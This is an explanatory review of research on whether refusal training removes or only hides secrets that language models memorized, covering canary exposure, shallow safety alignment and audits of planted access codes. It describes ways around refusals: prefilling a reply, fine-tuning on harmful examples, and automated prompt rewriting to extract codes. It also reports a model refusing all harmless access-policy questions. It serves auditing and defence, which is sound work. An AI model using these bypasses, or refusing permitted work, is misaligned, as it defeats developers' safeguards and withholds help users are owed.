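# Refusal training and memorized secrets: what is hidden and what is removed

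## Memorization, refusal and what removal would mean

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Developers set the weights in two broad stages. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that each token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, becomes more probable given the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently answer questions or refuse them. Alignment training then turns the base model into an assistant. People write sample answers for the model to imitate, and they also compare answers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes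 reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers the way people would, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that score well. Refusal training is the part of alignment training that teaches the model to decline certain requests, including requests for other people's private data.

Web pages and code repositories contain secrets, which here means strings such as passwords, access codes, email addresses and phone numbers. A model pretrained on text containing a secret may be able to repeat it, and a developer may then train the model to refuse. The refusal is easy to observe, but it is harder to find out whether the training removed the secret or only hid it.

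### Memorization and extraction

A model mostly learns general patterns, but it also stores a portion of its training data almost exactly. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorized a piece of training data if its weights contain that piece in some form, and someone has extracted the piece if they got the model to produce it. Extraction requires memorization, but a model can hold memorized text that nobody manages to extract. Barbero and Gu (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that models also readily reproduce material from their alignment training, so memorized data need not come from pretraining.

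Researchers mostly measure memorization by extraction, so their results depend on what counts as a match. For running text, the usual minimum is 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, because a shorter match may be a stock phrase or copied from the prompt. Secrets such as phone numbers are far shorter, so the case for extraction depends on how specific the string is. A model is very unlikely to produce ten random digits by luck, but it could more easily guess an email address made of a first name, a last name and an employer. A convincing test for such addresses needs a negative control, in which researchers make the same attempt on addresses the model never saw and measure how often it still produces a correct one.

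A failed extraction is only weak evidence against memorization, though a successful one is strong evidence for it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model. The researchers used the standard test, giving the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and having it continue with its most probable token at each step. The output matched the original for 36 tokens, but the correct next token ranked second, so the output diverged and the attempt counted as a failure. When the researchers instead sampled each token from the 40 most likely, in proportion to their probabilities, a single attempt had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole continuation.

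### A test for removal

A secret can stop appearing in a model's outputs through suppression or removal. Suppression makes the model output the secret less often, whatever remains in the weights. Removal leaves no information in the weights about what the secret was. The distinction matters most for unlearning, a loose family of methods meant to make a trained model lose chosen information without retraining it from scratch. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, observe that most unlearning methods for generative models work on outputs and have more in common with alignment training than with deletion. A model's weights have no equivalent of a database row that an engineer can find and delete.

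Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking whether the treated weights would be predictably different if the secret had been different. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which is 1948. Suppose it had been 1949, and every document in the training data gave that year instead. A developer trains one model on the 1948 data and another on the 1949 data, then applies the same unlearning method to both. Someone receives one of the two treated models, without knowing which, and may examine it in any way. If that person can do no better than chance at telling which data it was trained on, the method has removed the fact.

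In symbols, let Y be the secret, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after treatment. Removal requires

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

The letter I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely years, the initial uncertainty is one bit. An examiner who could always name the right year from the weights would gain the whole bit, and one who was right nine times in ten for either year would gain about half of it. For a random six-digit code, the uncertainty is about 20 bits, and removal requires that the weights reveal none of them. Training is partly random, so two runs never end in identical weights. The definition allows these chance differences, as long as the weights do not differ because of Y.

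A model can refuse every request for a secret and still fail this test. Suppose two assistants were trained on data that differed only in one access code, and both now decline to reveal it in the same words. Their conversations match, but their weights may still differ in a way that depends on the code. If a model passes the test, its weights contain no information about Y. Its outputs depend only on its weights, its input and chance, so no prompt, further training on unrelated data or inspection of its internals can recover Y better than guessing, unless somebody brings in knowledge of Y from outside.

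Deeb and Roger limit the definition to facts that nobody could practically guess from the rest of what a model knows. For example, general knowledge rules out the World Health Organization being a million years old, but it does not settle whether the organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The test therefore suits a random password better than an email address that follows a company's naming pattern, because a model could work out the address without ever having seen it.

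Deeb and Roger's definition of removal also allows a model to produce the removed information. Bogen and colleagues point out that if a developer deleted every record of a phone number and retrained a model from scratch, the model could still produce that number, because it would have learned the format of phone numbers. They rightly count this against the idea that removing information guarantees it won't appear in outputs. The number would still be gone from the weights in Deeb and Roger's sense, provided that the model was no more likely to produce it than if it had belonged to nobody.

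Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a real model, because that would take a great many complete training runs. Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly, by retraining a treated model on some of the hidden facts and checking whether it also recovers the others. They concede that safety does not strictly require removal, since information that is hard enough to reach may do no harm. They still aim for removal because developers tend to overestimate how hard their hidden information is to reach.

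### An illustrative calculation

The difference between suppression and removal shows up in a simple product:

P(secret output) = P(model starts to answer) × P(secret, given that it answers).

Suppose a model has memorized a six-digit access code. In this invented example, before refusal training the model starts to answer 95% of requests for the code, and 60% of its answers are correct. Refusal training cuts the share of requests it starts to answer to 0.1%, but when it does answer, it is still correct 60% of the time. If a method had removed the code instead, the model could only guess, and its answers would be correct one time in a million.

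| State of the model | Starts to answer | Secret, if it answers | Secret, per sample | At least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 | practically certain |
| After refusal training | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.0006 | about 99.8% |
| After removal, answering freely | 0.95 | 0.000001 | 0.00000095 | about 1% |
| After removal, still refusing | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | about 0.001% |

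The last column is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance per sample and n is the number of samples. Hayes and colleagues use the same formula to calculate the risk over many attempts from the probability for one attempt. They tested it on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, drawing 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the predicted and observed rates agreed.

Refusal training in this example cuts the leak rate by a factor of nearly a thousand, which helps considerably against accidental disclosure. It helps much less against someone who keeps asking. On average, the 10,000 samples would include ten answers, and six of the ten would give the same code, so the repetition alone would mark it as the likely secret. After removal, a model that answered freely would produce about 9,500 scattered guesses, with nothing to single out the right one. However, someone who could check guesses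 elsewhere, as a thief can with card numbers, would not need repetition to find it. A small test would probably miss the refusing model's leak, since a tester who asked 100 times would see none about 94% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent, each with the same chance of success, so it does not apply to a service that always returns the same reply to the same question. It also assumes that refusal training changes only the first probability. The removal rows further assume that a model without the secret is equally likely to guess any of the million codes. Removal lowers the second probability to the level of guessing, but a low second probability in one test does not establish removal, because the model may behave differently under another kind of question or after more training.

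### How deep refusal training goes

The best-known evidence on whether refusal training leaves the second probability unchanged comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They tested Llama 2 and Gemma, two families of open models whose base and aligned versions are both public, on 330 harmful instructions. The aligned models' replies were very uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

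The researchers then gave the base models, which had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal and had them continue. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful outputs fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Base models can already continue a refusal once it has been started, so alignment training can get nearly all of its visible effect by making the first few words likely.

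To see whether training had taken that shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base models token by token along harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero where two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. When they got an aligned model past its opening refusal, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%. They write the extreme case as a product much like the one above, in which training drives the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and leaves the rest of the answer certain, given that token.

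In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why refusal training makes nearly all its changes to the opening of a response. Training changes weights in proportion to how much is left to learn at each token. After "I cannot", a base model already expects the rest of a refusal, so the later tokens provide little training signal. Their proof assumes that the probability of each later token approaches 1. In two Llama models, this probability rose sharply after the opening but levelled off around 0.5, so the theorem describes a tendency. Refusal examples also contain no access codes, so they don't directly correct what the model would write if it began to answer. However, all tokens share the same weights, so refusal training may still affect the model's recall of the code.

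Newer models show the same pattern. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that once a harmful answer was under way, refusal rates in several open model families, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, fell from about 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate took longer to fall but also dropped below 25%.

Shallow refusal results from common training methods, however, and other methods produce deeper refusal. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. This raised the model's divergence from the base model well into the response, with little loss of general quality. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in a staged order lowered the probability of unsafe tokens about three times as much overall as a standard method, with a 2.7-fold gain between tokens 20 and 100.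 *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they reply, found that divergence was high throughout the response to safety questions.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) is an intermediate case. Its model writes an assessment of the request before committing to a decision. The effect of training spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision, after which the trained and untrained models converge.

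These results weaken the second assumption for models trained in such ways, and the 0.60 in the example might well fall along with the 0.001. But they don't show that training removed what it suppressed, because a large divergence shows a change in what the model tends to write and is little evidence of what the weights still hold. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied models that had learned to reason about safety policies from stronger models, and found unsafe behavior left over from the base model. The unsafe answers were those closest to what the base model would have written. Often, more than half of eight sampled replies to the same request were safe and the rest were unsafe, which is the situation the formula for repeated sampling describes.

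*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* concludes that safety training lowers the probability of a behavior without eliminating the capability, but it generalizes from studies of reasoning skills. Qi and colleagues, and later Lyu and colleagues, tested harmful instructions, which a model answers by drawing on broad knowledge. A memorized code is a single fact, and it could be more or less fragile under training than broad knowledge is. Finding out would require experiments with memorized strings, including planted ones, for which researchers can compute exposure, a score in bits for how highly the model ranks the true secret among the alternatives.

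### Three kinds of access

How much a small first probability protects a secret depends on what a person can do with the model.

A person with only chat access can send and receive text, while the developer decides how the model samples its replies and can cap the number of requests. Hayes and colleagues suggest setting that cap below the number an extraction would need. Some services have let users write the beginning of the model's reply. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 open and 8 commercial models, identifies this as a safety risk. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered such a feature for its Claude models. Anthropic has since withdrawn it from at least one, Claude Opus 4.6, which rejects such requests with an error, according to Laravel News.

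A fine-tuning service lets a customer change a model's weights without holding them. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them for the customer to use. Google Cloud offers this for Gemini models and says it adjusts the weights to fit the customer's labeled data. Refusals are vulnerable to fine-tuning. In one experiment by Qi and colleagues, six small updates on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first few tokens of its answers.

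The provider still runs the training, however, and can restrict it. When the same researchers penalized changes to the opening tokens, the rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples was 4.6%, against 88.9% without the penalty. A provider can also close the service. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on its self-serve platform in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. As Cooper notes, a fine-tuned copy is no longer the model that the public uses. But if the copy outputs a secret that was absent from the fine-tuning data and too specific to guess, the original weights held that secret, even if no ordinary user could have reached it.

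None of these limits apply to someone who has the weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released the full weights of its model Inkling for download in July 2026 and also lets customers fine-tune the model through the company's own service. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model without supervision, start its reply with any words, and examine its internal activations. An auditor who knows the secret and wants to find out whether the model has memorized it no longer needs to sample 10,000 times, because running the known string through the model once gives the string's exact probability. The holder of the weights therefore controls the first factor in the product, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

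## Planted secrets as a measure of memorization

Memorization of real secrets is hard to study because outsiders seldom know which secrets a model's training data contained or how often each occurred. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting secrets in the training data themselves. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard method and called the planted strings canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of gas.

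The method starts from a template, such as "The random number is" followed by nine blanks. The researchers fill the blanks with random digits, insert the resulting sentence, called a canary, into the training data a chosen number of times, and train the model as usual. They then rank the canary against every other sentence they could have planted, by the probability the model assigns to each. Because the digits are random, a canary at or near the top of the ranking means the model has almost certainly memorized it.

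The canary's probability alone is a poor measure of memorization. Carlini and colleagues point out that any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Candidates from the same template differ only in their random part, so general knowledge of English favors none of them much over the others.

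### The exposure score

Carlini and colleagues turn the rank into a score in bits, which they call exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

A six-digit code has a million candidates, and log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9. If the true code ranks first, its exposure is 19.9 − 0 = 19.9 bits, the maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 19.9 − 10.0, or about 10 bits. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses needed by someone who tries the candidates in the model's order. That person would find the code ranked 1,000th in 1,000 guesses, while someone without the model would need about 500,000 on average. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) reports a case between chance and full memorization. Six-digit canaries in a model trained on Wikipedia text took a median of 9,018 guesses to find, an exposure of about 6.8 bits.

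*A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) shows that if a model had memorized nothing, its canaries would rank at random, with a median exposure of 1 and a mean of about 1.44, not 0. A quarter of them would score 2 or more by chance. By the same reasoning, one in eight would score at least 3, and about one in a thousand at least 10. A score of 3 for a single canary is therefore weak evidence of memorization, while a median of 3 over a hundred canaries is strong evidence.

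The unplanted candidates are a negative control. If the canaries' median exposure is 3, a cutoff that includes half of the canaries also includes one in eight of the strings absent from the training data. The maximum score depends on the number of candidates, so scores from tests with different numbers are not directly comparable.

### Why probabilities show more than generated text

In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues planted the number 281265017 in a small collection of financial news. After training, the model gave it the highest probability of all one billion possible numbers, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But someone who gave the model the opening words and took the most probable character at each step would not have found it, because the most probable first digit was 0, not 2.

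Ranking also helps show whether refusal training has changed more than the chance that a model starts to answer. Suppose the training makes a model a thousand times less likely to answer a request for a six-digit code. If every candidate's probability falls by the same factor, their order doesn't change, and a code that ranked first still has an exposure of 19.9 bits. If its exposure fell, training would also have changed which code ranks first, but it might not have removed the true code.

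To calculate exposure, a tester needs the model's probabilities for strings the tester chooses, which chat services normally don't provide. The tester must also know the template and the words around the secret. Exposure is therefore mainly a tool for developers and auditors, and it can detect memorization that an ordinary user could not practically exploit.

### From small models to Smart Compose

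Most of the models in *The Secret Sharer* were tiny by current standards and used an older design than today's chatbots. One had about 600,000 weights and was trained on 5 megabytes of financial news plus a single sentence containing a social security number. When the researchers supplied the first two to four digits, the model completed the rest. They had stopped training when the model's error on unseen text was lowest, so overtraining does not explain why it memorized the number.

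They also tested whether secrets with high exposure can be extracted. They trained models on nine-digit canaries, varying the number of copies and the training settings, and then tried to recover each canary with a search guided by the model's probabilities. The search always succeeded when estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. With a billion candidates, the true maximum is about 30. The estimates can exceed it because they come from a curve fitted to a sample of candidates, and they keep rising as the canary becomes more likely relative to the others.

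The number of copies needed for memorization varied widely. In an English-to-Vietnamese translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, one copy made a canary about a thousand times more likely than chance, and the model had fully memorized it after four copies. Memorization also depended on training settings. Carlini and colleagues planted a string of eight random words five times in Wikipedia text and trained many models on it. Some were about equally good at predicting text but differed greatly in how strongly they had memorized the canary.

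Their largest test was on Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Google trained it on the emails of millions of people, so a phrase memorized from one person's messages could appear as a suggestion in someone else's. The canaries were phrases of five or seven words with one or three random words in the middle. The researchers planted them between 1 and 10,000 times and trained the full model on a billion sequences of words. The model showed no sign of memorizing canaries planted only once. At 10,000 copies, exposure reached only about 10, meaning the canary was roughly a thousand times more likely than a random alternative, but this was still far too low for the search to find it.

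Canaries are artificial, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for real secrets in emails from the energy company Enron that American regulators had made public. They trained a separate model on the messages of each person who had sent a credit card or social security number. The ten numbers they report had exposures from 10 to 52, and the search recovered three of them. Standard techniques against overfitting did not stop the models from memorizing canaries. Differentially private training, which limits each example's effect on the weights and adds noise, reduced exposure to near chance.

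### Copies, corpus size and forgetting

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to pretraining modern language models. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. They also trained a twin of each model on the same text with added material, including book passages, biographies of invented people, court cases, chat logs and test questions. They randomly assigned each item to appear between 0 and 256 times. Together, the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

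The table shows how well the models' probabilities separate biographies in their training data from biographies that were not. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen inserted biography gets a higher score than one with zero copies, so 50% means no detectable memorization. All three models were trained on the 500-billion-token corpus.

| Copies of each biography | 1B model | 8B model | 8B twin without insertions |
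|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 54% | 49% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% | 50% |
| 16 | 70% | 90% | 52% |
| 64 | 93% | 100% | 49% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 52% |

A single copy of a secret produced almost no memorization, and the larger model memorized secrets from fewer copies than the smaller one. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-weight model memorized less on nearly every test when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. Memorization depends on how common a secret is relative to the rest of the training text, which fits the low exposure in Smart Compose. The thresholds in the table don't apply to commercial models because these are often larger and train on far more text. Llama 3, for example, trained on 15 trillion tokens.

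Probabilities again revealed memorization at fewer copies than generated text did. In the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, probabilities showed a significant effect for Wikipedia passages with four copies, while word-for-word continuations did not show one until 16 copies.

Six more models, each with 1 billion weights, received the insertions during only part of their training. When all the insertions came in the last quarter, the final model memorized more than a model that received them throughout. The final model showed no memorization in the researchers' tests when all the insertions came in the first quarter, but versions saved during training show that the early material had been memorized. For passages with 256 copies, the scores rose while the copies were arriving, peaked after the last one and then fell as training continued on other text. Carlini and colleagues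 had seen a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with exposure jumping each time the canary appeared and often falling before it appeared again.

This is good evidence that models do forget. Nobody had trained these models to withhold anything, so a new reluctance to answer cannot explain the decline, and the decline appeared in the probabilities as well as in the output. But it does not prove that the passages were removed. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorized, and they did not try to revive the forgotten passages with further training. The model that saw the insertions in the first quarter of training also went on to train on about 75 billion more tokens. Refusal training usually involves far less text, so we can't assume it would have the same effect.

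### When the model can copy the secret

The number of copies is a poor guide to memorization if the model can read the secret in its input. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, using fine-tuning experiments at OpenAI. In fine-tuning, each training example pairs an input with the response the model should learn to give. Here the response always contained a code, which was visible, encoded or redacted in the input. After training, the researchers tested whether the model could still supply the code when it was hidden from the input.

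In one task, four Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion weights learned to rewrite emails that included 64 canaries, each with a four-digit code. When each canary appeared 64 times, the models trained on redacted inputs recovered all 64 codes, while those trained on visible or encoded codes recovered none.

Repeating the codes far more often made little difference. In a financial question-answering task, the 14-billion-weight model saw each visible code 512 times during training. It perfectly copied whatever code the input contained, even one the researchers had substituted. When the code was hidden at test time, median exposure was 0.87, no better than chance. When the training inputs were redacted, median exposure reached its maximum of 13.29 after 32 appearances.

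This is probably because training changes the weights in proportion to how much is left to learn, the same reason Lyu and colleagues gave for shallow refusals. A model that can read the code in its input predicts it easily by copying, so training does little to store the code in the weights. The model can reduce its error only by memorizing the code when the input hides it.

A version of the experiment with screenshots shows how much a test of generated text can miss. After a model with 32 billion weights saw each redacted canary 16 times, the right code ranked first among 20,000 candidates in 199 of 216 tests, but the model generated it in only 73. When the model saw each canary 32 times, the code ranked first in every test and the model nearly always generated it.

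Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that timing has a more complicated effect than the Hubble results suggest. They fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on bank customers' queries in which each canary appeared eight times. With a constant learning rate, which sets the size of the changes to the weights, median exposure was 3.68 for early canaries and 13.29 for late ones. When the learning rate shrank during training, the order reversed, with 8.76 for early canaries and 1.32 for late ones. Yet the Hubble models memorized late material best even though their learning rate also fell during pretraining, to a tenth of its peak. A secret's place in the training data is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will forget it.

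Canaries can affect one another. In the financial task, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 1.07 when every other canary also appeared four times, and 13.29 when some of the others appeared as many as 256 times. The total number of canary examples also rose from 128 to 2,720, so the comparison does not isolate the influence of one canary on another. Wei and colleagues found little interference between different kinds of inserted material, but planting many similar codes may change the memorization that the test is supposed to measure.

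### Planted codes and real people's details

Memorization of a random code is easy to measure because the code appears in a fixed sentence a known number of times and has no connection to anything else in the data. These features also make the code unlike most personal information, which may appear in many different sentences, alongside related facts.

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of wording by training models on biographies paraphrased differently each time. At high copy counts, the 8-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on identical copies when given only a person's name and asked to choose among possible details. A count of exact duplicates could therefore understate the risk to someone whose details appear in many versions.

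A result for one kind of string also does not reliably predict the result for another, even when both come from the same document. From the same biography, the models reproduced email addresses with high accuracy under every kind of prompt. They could reproduce a long random identifier when the prompt contained all of the preceding biography, but not when it contained only the name.

Exposure is also harder to interpret for real details, because the formula needs a list of alternatives that were equally plausible before training. Random digits provide such a list, but without one, the score for a guessable email address would reflect both memorization and good guessing.

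Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to trends and comparisons, and say that their results do not directly measure the extraction risk for real private records. The Enron test suggests that real secrets can be memorized much as canaries are, but it covered only ten reported numbers in small models. A low score for a canary is reassuring only if the real data would be no easier to memorize, and the visible codes show that this assumption can fail badly. These experiments also measured memorization without then training the model to refuse. CanaryBench, a later test with planted secrets, adds that step.

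## Planted secrets after graded refusal training

In the CanaryBench experiments, Feng and Stiller (2026, *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*) planted secrets in open models, trained the models to refuse to reveal them, and counted how many they could still extract. Each secret, or canary, is a random 16-character string that serves as the access code of an invented project. The characters come from a set of 32, so there are 32¹⁶, or 2⁸⁰, possible codes, far too many to guess by chance.

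The researchers planted the codes by fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. They varied the amount of refusal training in five levels, each of which includes the refusals of the levels below it:

- L0 has the secrets and no refusals.
- L1 adds refusals of direct requests for a secret.
- L2 adds refusals of requests about a secret's attributes.
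- L3 adds refusals of requests for a secret in encoded form.
- L4 adds refusals of harmless questions on neighboring topics, such as the policy for changing access codes.

Each level is a separate model. The surviving code trains a new set of extra weights for each one, on the secrets and the refusals together. A commercial developer would normally train on the secrets first, unknowingly, and add the refusals later.

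A reply counts as a leak if it contains the whole 16-character code, ignoring spaces and punctuation. A code written in base64, a common way of encoding data as text, also counts. A reply that contains only 15 of the characters, or disguises the code in some other way, does not count.

### More queries, more secrets

The main search covered 423 pairs of a secret and a trained model, using 57 models at levels L2 to L4 from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families. An automated program repeatedly rewrote its prompts to get around the refusals. The table gives the share of secrets the program had not recovered, averaged over the models.

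| Queries per secret | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets not recovered | 82.21% | 76.19% | 69.96% | 61.03% | 51.13% |

An auditor who stopped at 16 queries would have missed almost two-thirds of the secrets that the program eventually found. Each doubling of the budget also recovered more secrets than the one before, so more queries would probably have found more, and the 51.13% is not an estimate of how many secrets were safe.

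Because the researchers knew each secret, the program could score every reply by its longest run of correct characters and build new prompts from the most successful ones. This is reasonable in an audit, where the aim is to find leaks, but an outsider without those scores would probably recover fewer secrets with the same number of queries.

Results also differed widely between models. After 256 queries, the share of canaries not recovered ranged from 29% for one version of Qwen3-14B to 78% for one version of Qwen3-8B. Some of this variation may be due to how the canaries were planted. Pools ranged from 8 to 32 canaries, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the other canaries planted alongside a given canary can change how well a model memorizes it.

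Across nine model versions, a second search with 128 queries per secret recovered 42.26% of the secrets at L2, 31.08% at L3 and 27.65% at L4. In the largest model, Qwen3-235B, it recovered 37.5% at L2 and 25% at L4. Secrets were harder to extract from models with more refusal training, but the search still recovered about a quarter of them at the highest level. Neither search covered L0 or L1, so we can't tell how much protection the first refusals gave.

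L4 also made at least some models less useful. On 200 general-knowledge questions, no L4 model scored more than 1.5 percentage points below its L0 counterpart. But an L4 version of Qwen3-8B used a phrase such as "cannot" or "sorry" in every reply to 64 harmless questions about access rules and audit logs. Counting such phrases is a crude test, since a helpful answer can contain them too, but their presence in every reply suggests that the model had learned to avoid the whole subject.

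A model that doesn't refuse may still give a wrong code. Feng and Stiller examined 26,854 stored replies and found a string in the format of a canary in 11,400 of them. Of these, 6,426 (56%) contained the right secret. This percentage is a measured counterpart to the second probability in the earlier product, the chance that an answer is correct once the model gives one, but a rough one, because the replies came from models at every level, including L0, and some came from searches that scored replies against the secret. Someone who did not know the secret could not tell a right code from a wrong one by its format.

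### Checking every prompt on a list

A failed search leaves open whether some other prompt would have worked. Feng and Stiller settled this for a limited set of prompts. They divided a request into four parts, wrote eight versions of each, and combined them in every possible way, giving 8⁴ = 4,096 prompts per secret.

The researchers ran every prompt on 48 targets, each being one secret in one fine-tuned model. The targets were eight secrets at each of three levels, in both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. As a negative control, they ran the same prompts on the two original models, which had not been trained on the secrets, adding 16 control targets. When they ran the prompts one at a time, 30 of the 48 fine-tuned targets leaked on at least one prompt, and none of the controls did.

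| Level | Qwen3-8B: secrets leaked | Qwen3-8B: leaking prompts | Qwen3-32B: secrets leaked | Qwen3-32B: leaking prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| L2 | 5 of 8 | 217 | 8 of 8 | 1,084 |
| L3 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 7 of 8 | 997 |
| L4 | 2 of 8 | 46 | 8 of 8 | 141 |

Each count of leaking prompts in the table is out of 32,768 prompts, 4,096 for each of eight secrets. In the larger model, further refusal training from L2 to L4 reduced the number of leaking prompts by 87%, but all eight secrets leaked at both levels.

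The results do not improve steadily from level to level. In Qwen3-8B, no secret leaked at L3 but two did at L4, even though L4 includes all the L3 refusals. One secret in Qwen3-32B leaked on 20 prompts at L2, 722 at L3 and 7 at L4. Each row comes from a single training run per model, so chance differences between runs could explain much of this variation.

Even a complete check applies only to the way the researchers ran the model. When they ran the prompts in batches of eight, 31 targets leaked, compared with 30 when they ran the prompts one at a time. The extra target was a secret in Qwen3-8B at L4, which leaked on one prompt. A second full run of single prompts reproduced every reply from the first, so the difference was not random noise between repeats.

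### How much a clean sample rules out

An auditor can rarely run every prompt, and the complete results make it possible to calculate what a smaller audit would miss. Suppose w of the N prompts on a list leak, and an auditor picks B of them at random without repeats. The chance of missing every leak is

P(miss) = C(N − w, B) / C(N, B),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one leaking prompt among 4,096 and a sample of 256, the formula reduces to (4,096 − 256) / 4,096, or 93.75%. The audit finds the leak only 6.25% of the time, which is simply the share of the list that it covers.

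| Leaking prompts among 4,096 | Chance that 256 random prompts find one | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25% | 3,892 |
| 7 | 36% | 1,426 |
| 20 | 73% | 569 |

Thirteen of the 30 leaking targets leaked on seven or fewer prompts. Largely because of these targets, a random sample of 256 prompts would, on average, miss every leak in 41.06% of the leaking targets.

A clean sample does put a limit on how common leaks are. If 256 random prompts from the list of 4,096 produce no leaks, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 46 prompts on the list leak, or about 1.1%. This may be enough for a developer who wants to know how often ordinary users will see a secret, if the list resembles what users ask. It is little reassurance to the person whose secret it is, because one leaking prompt is enough to disclose it.

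Feng and Stiller tried choosing prompts with a rule that favored those similar to prompts that had already leaked. With 256 prompts, the rule typically found 27.55% of a target's leaking prompts, compared with an expected 6.25% for random choice. But it typically missed 43.33% of the leaking targets altogether, slightly more than random choice would. The rule has no leaks to work from until it finds the first one, and that leak is already enough to show that the target is unsafe.

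The automated search also missed leaks. Thirty targets went through both the search and the complete check. In 15 of them, the search found nothing in 256 queries, but 10 of those 15 leaked in the complete check. The two methods used different prompts, so 10 out of 15 is not a strict error rate, but a failed search was clearly poor evidence that a model would not leak its secret.

### Why one leak is easier to establish than none

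The 4,096 prompts are a tiny part of what a user could type. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, so an auditor can't try them all. Feng and Stiller show that it is hard in general to prove, by analyzing the weights, that none of them leaks a secret.

A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Can this model leak the secret?" is in NP when prompts and replies have a maximum length, because anyone can check a yes answer by running a prompt that leaks the secret. The question is also NP-complete, so a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for every question in NP. The opposite question, "Does every prompt keep the secret safe?", is co-NP-complete, which means that a no answer is quick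 to check, here by running one leaking prompt, and that the question is at least as hard as any other with that property. Unless NP and co-NP are the same class, which most computer scientists doubt, no system of short, quickly checkable proofs can cover every safe model.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a model. The puzzle is to decide whether a formula with many true-or-false variables can be made true by any combination of values. Feng and Stiller construct a model that outputs the secret only if the prompt spells out such a combination. Finding a leak then means solving the puzzle, and proving that there is no leak means proving that the puzzle has no solution. These results assume that the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. If it picks tokens at random, and the guarantee is that no prompt leaks the secret with more than some fixed probability, certification is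 at least as hard. It is probably harder, because checking even one prompt may require counting how many of the possible random choices lead to a leak.

These worst-case results about constructed models don't show that Qwen3 or any other particular model is impossible to certify, and Feng and Stiller identify some simplified designs for which a fast method exists. They also note a workaround, a trusted filter that replaces every reply containing the secret. This guarantees that the secret doesn't get through in any form the filter can recognize. The guarantee applies only to the replies, because the filter doesn't change the model's weights.

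### The 18 targets that never leaked

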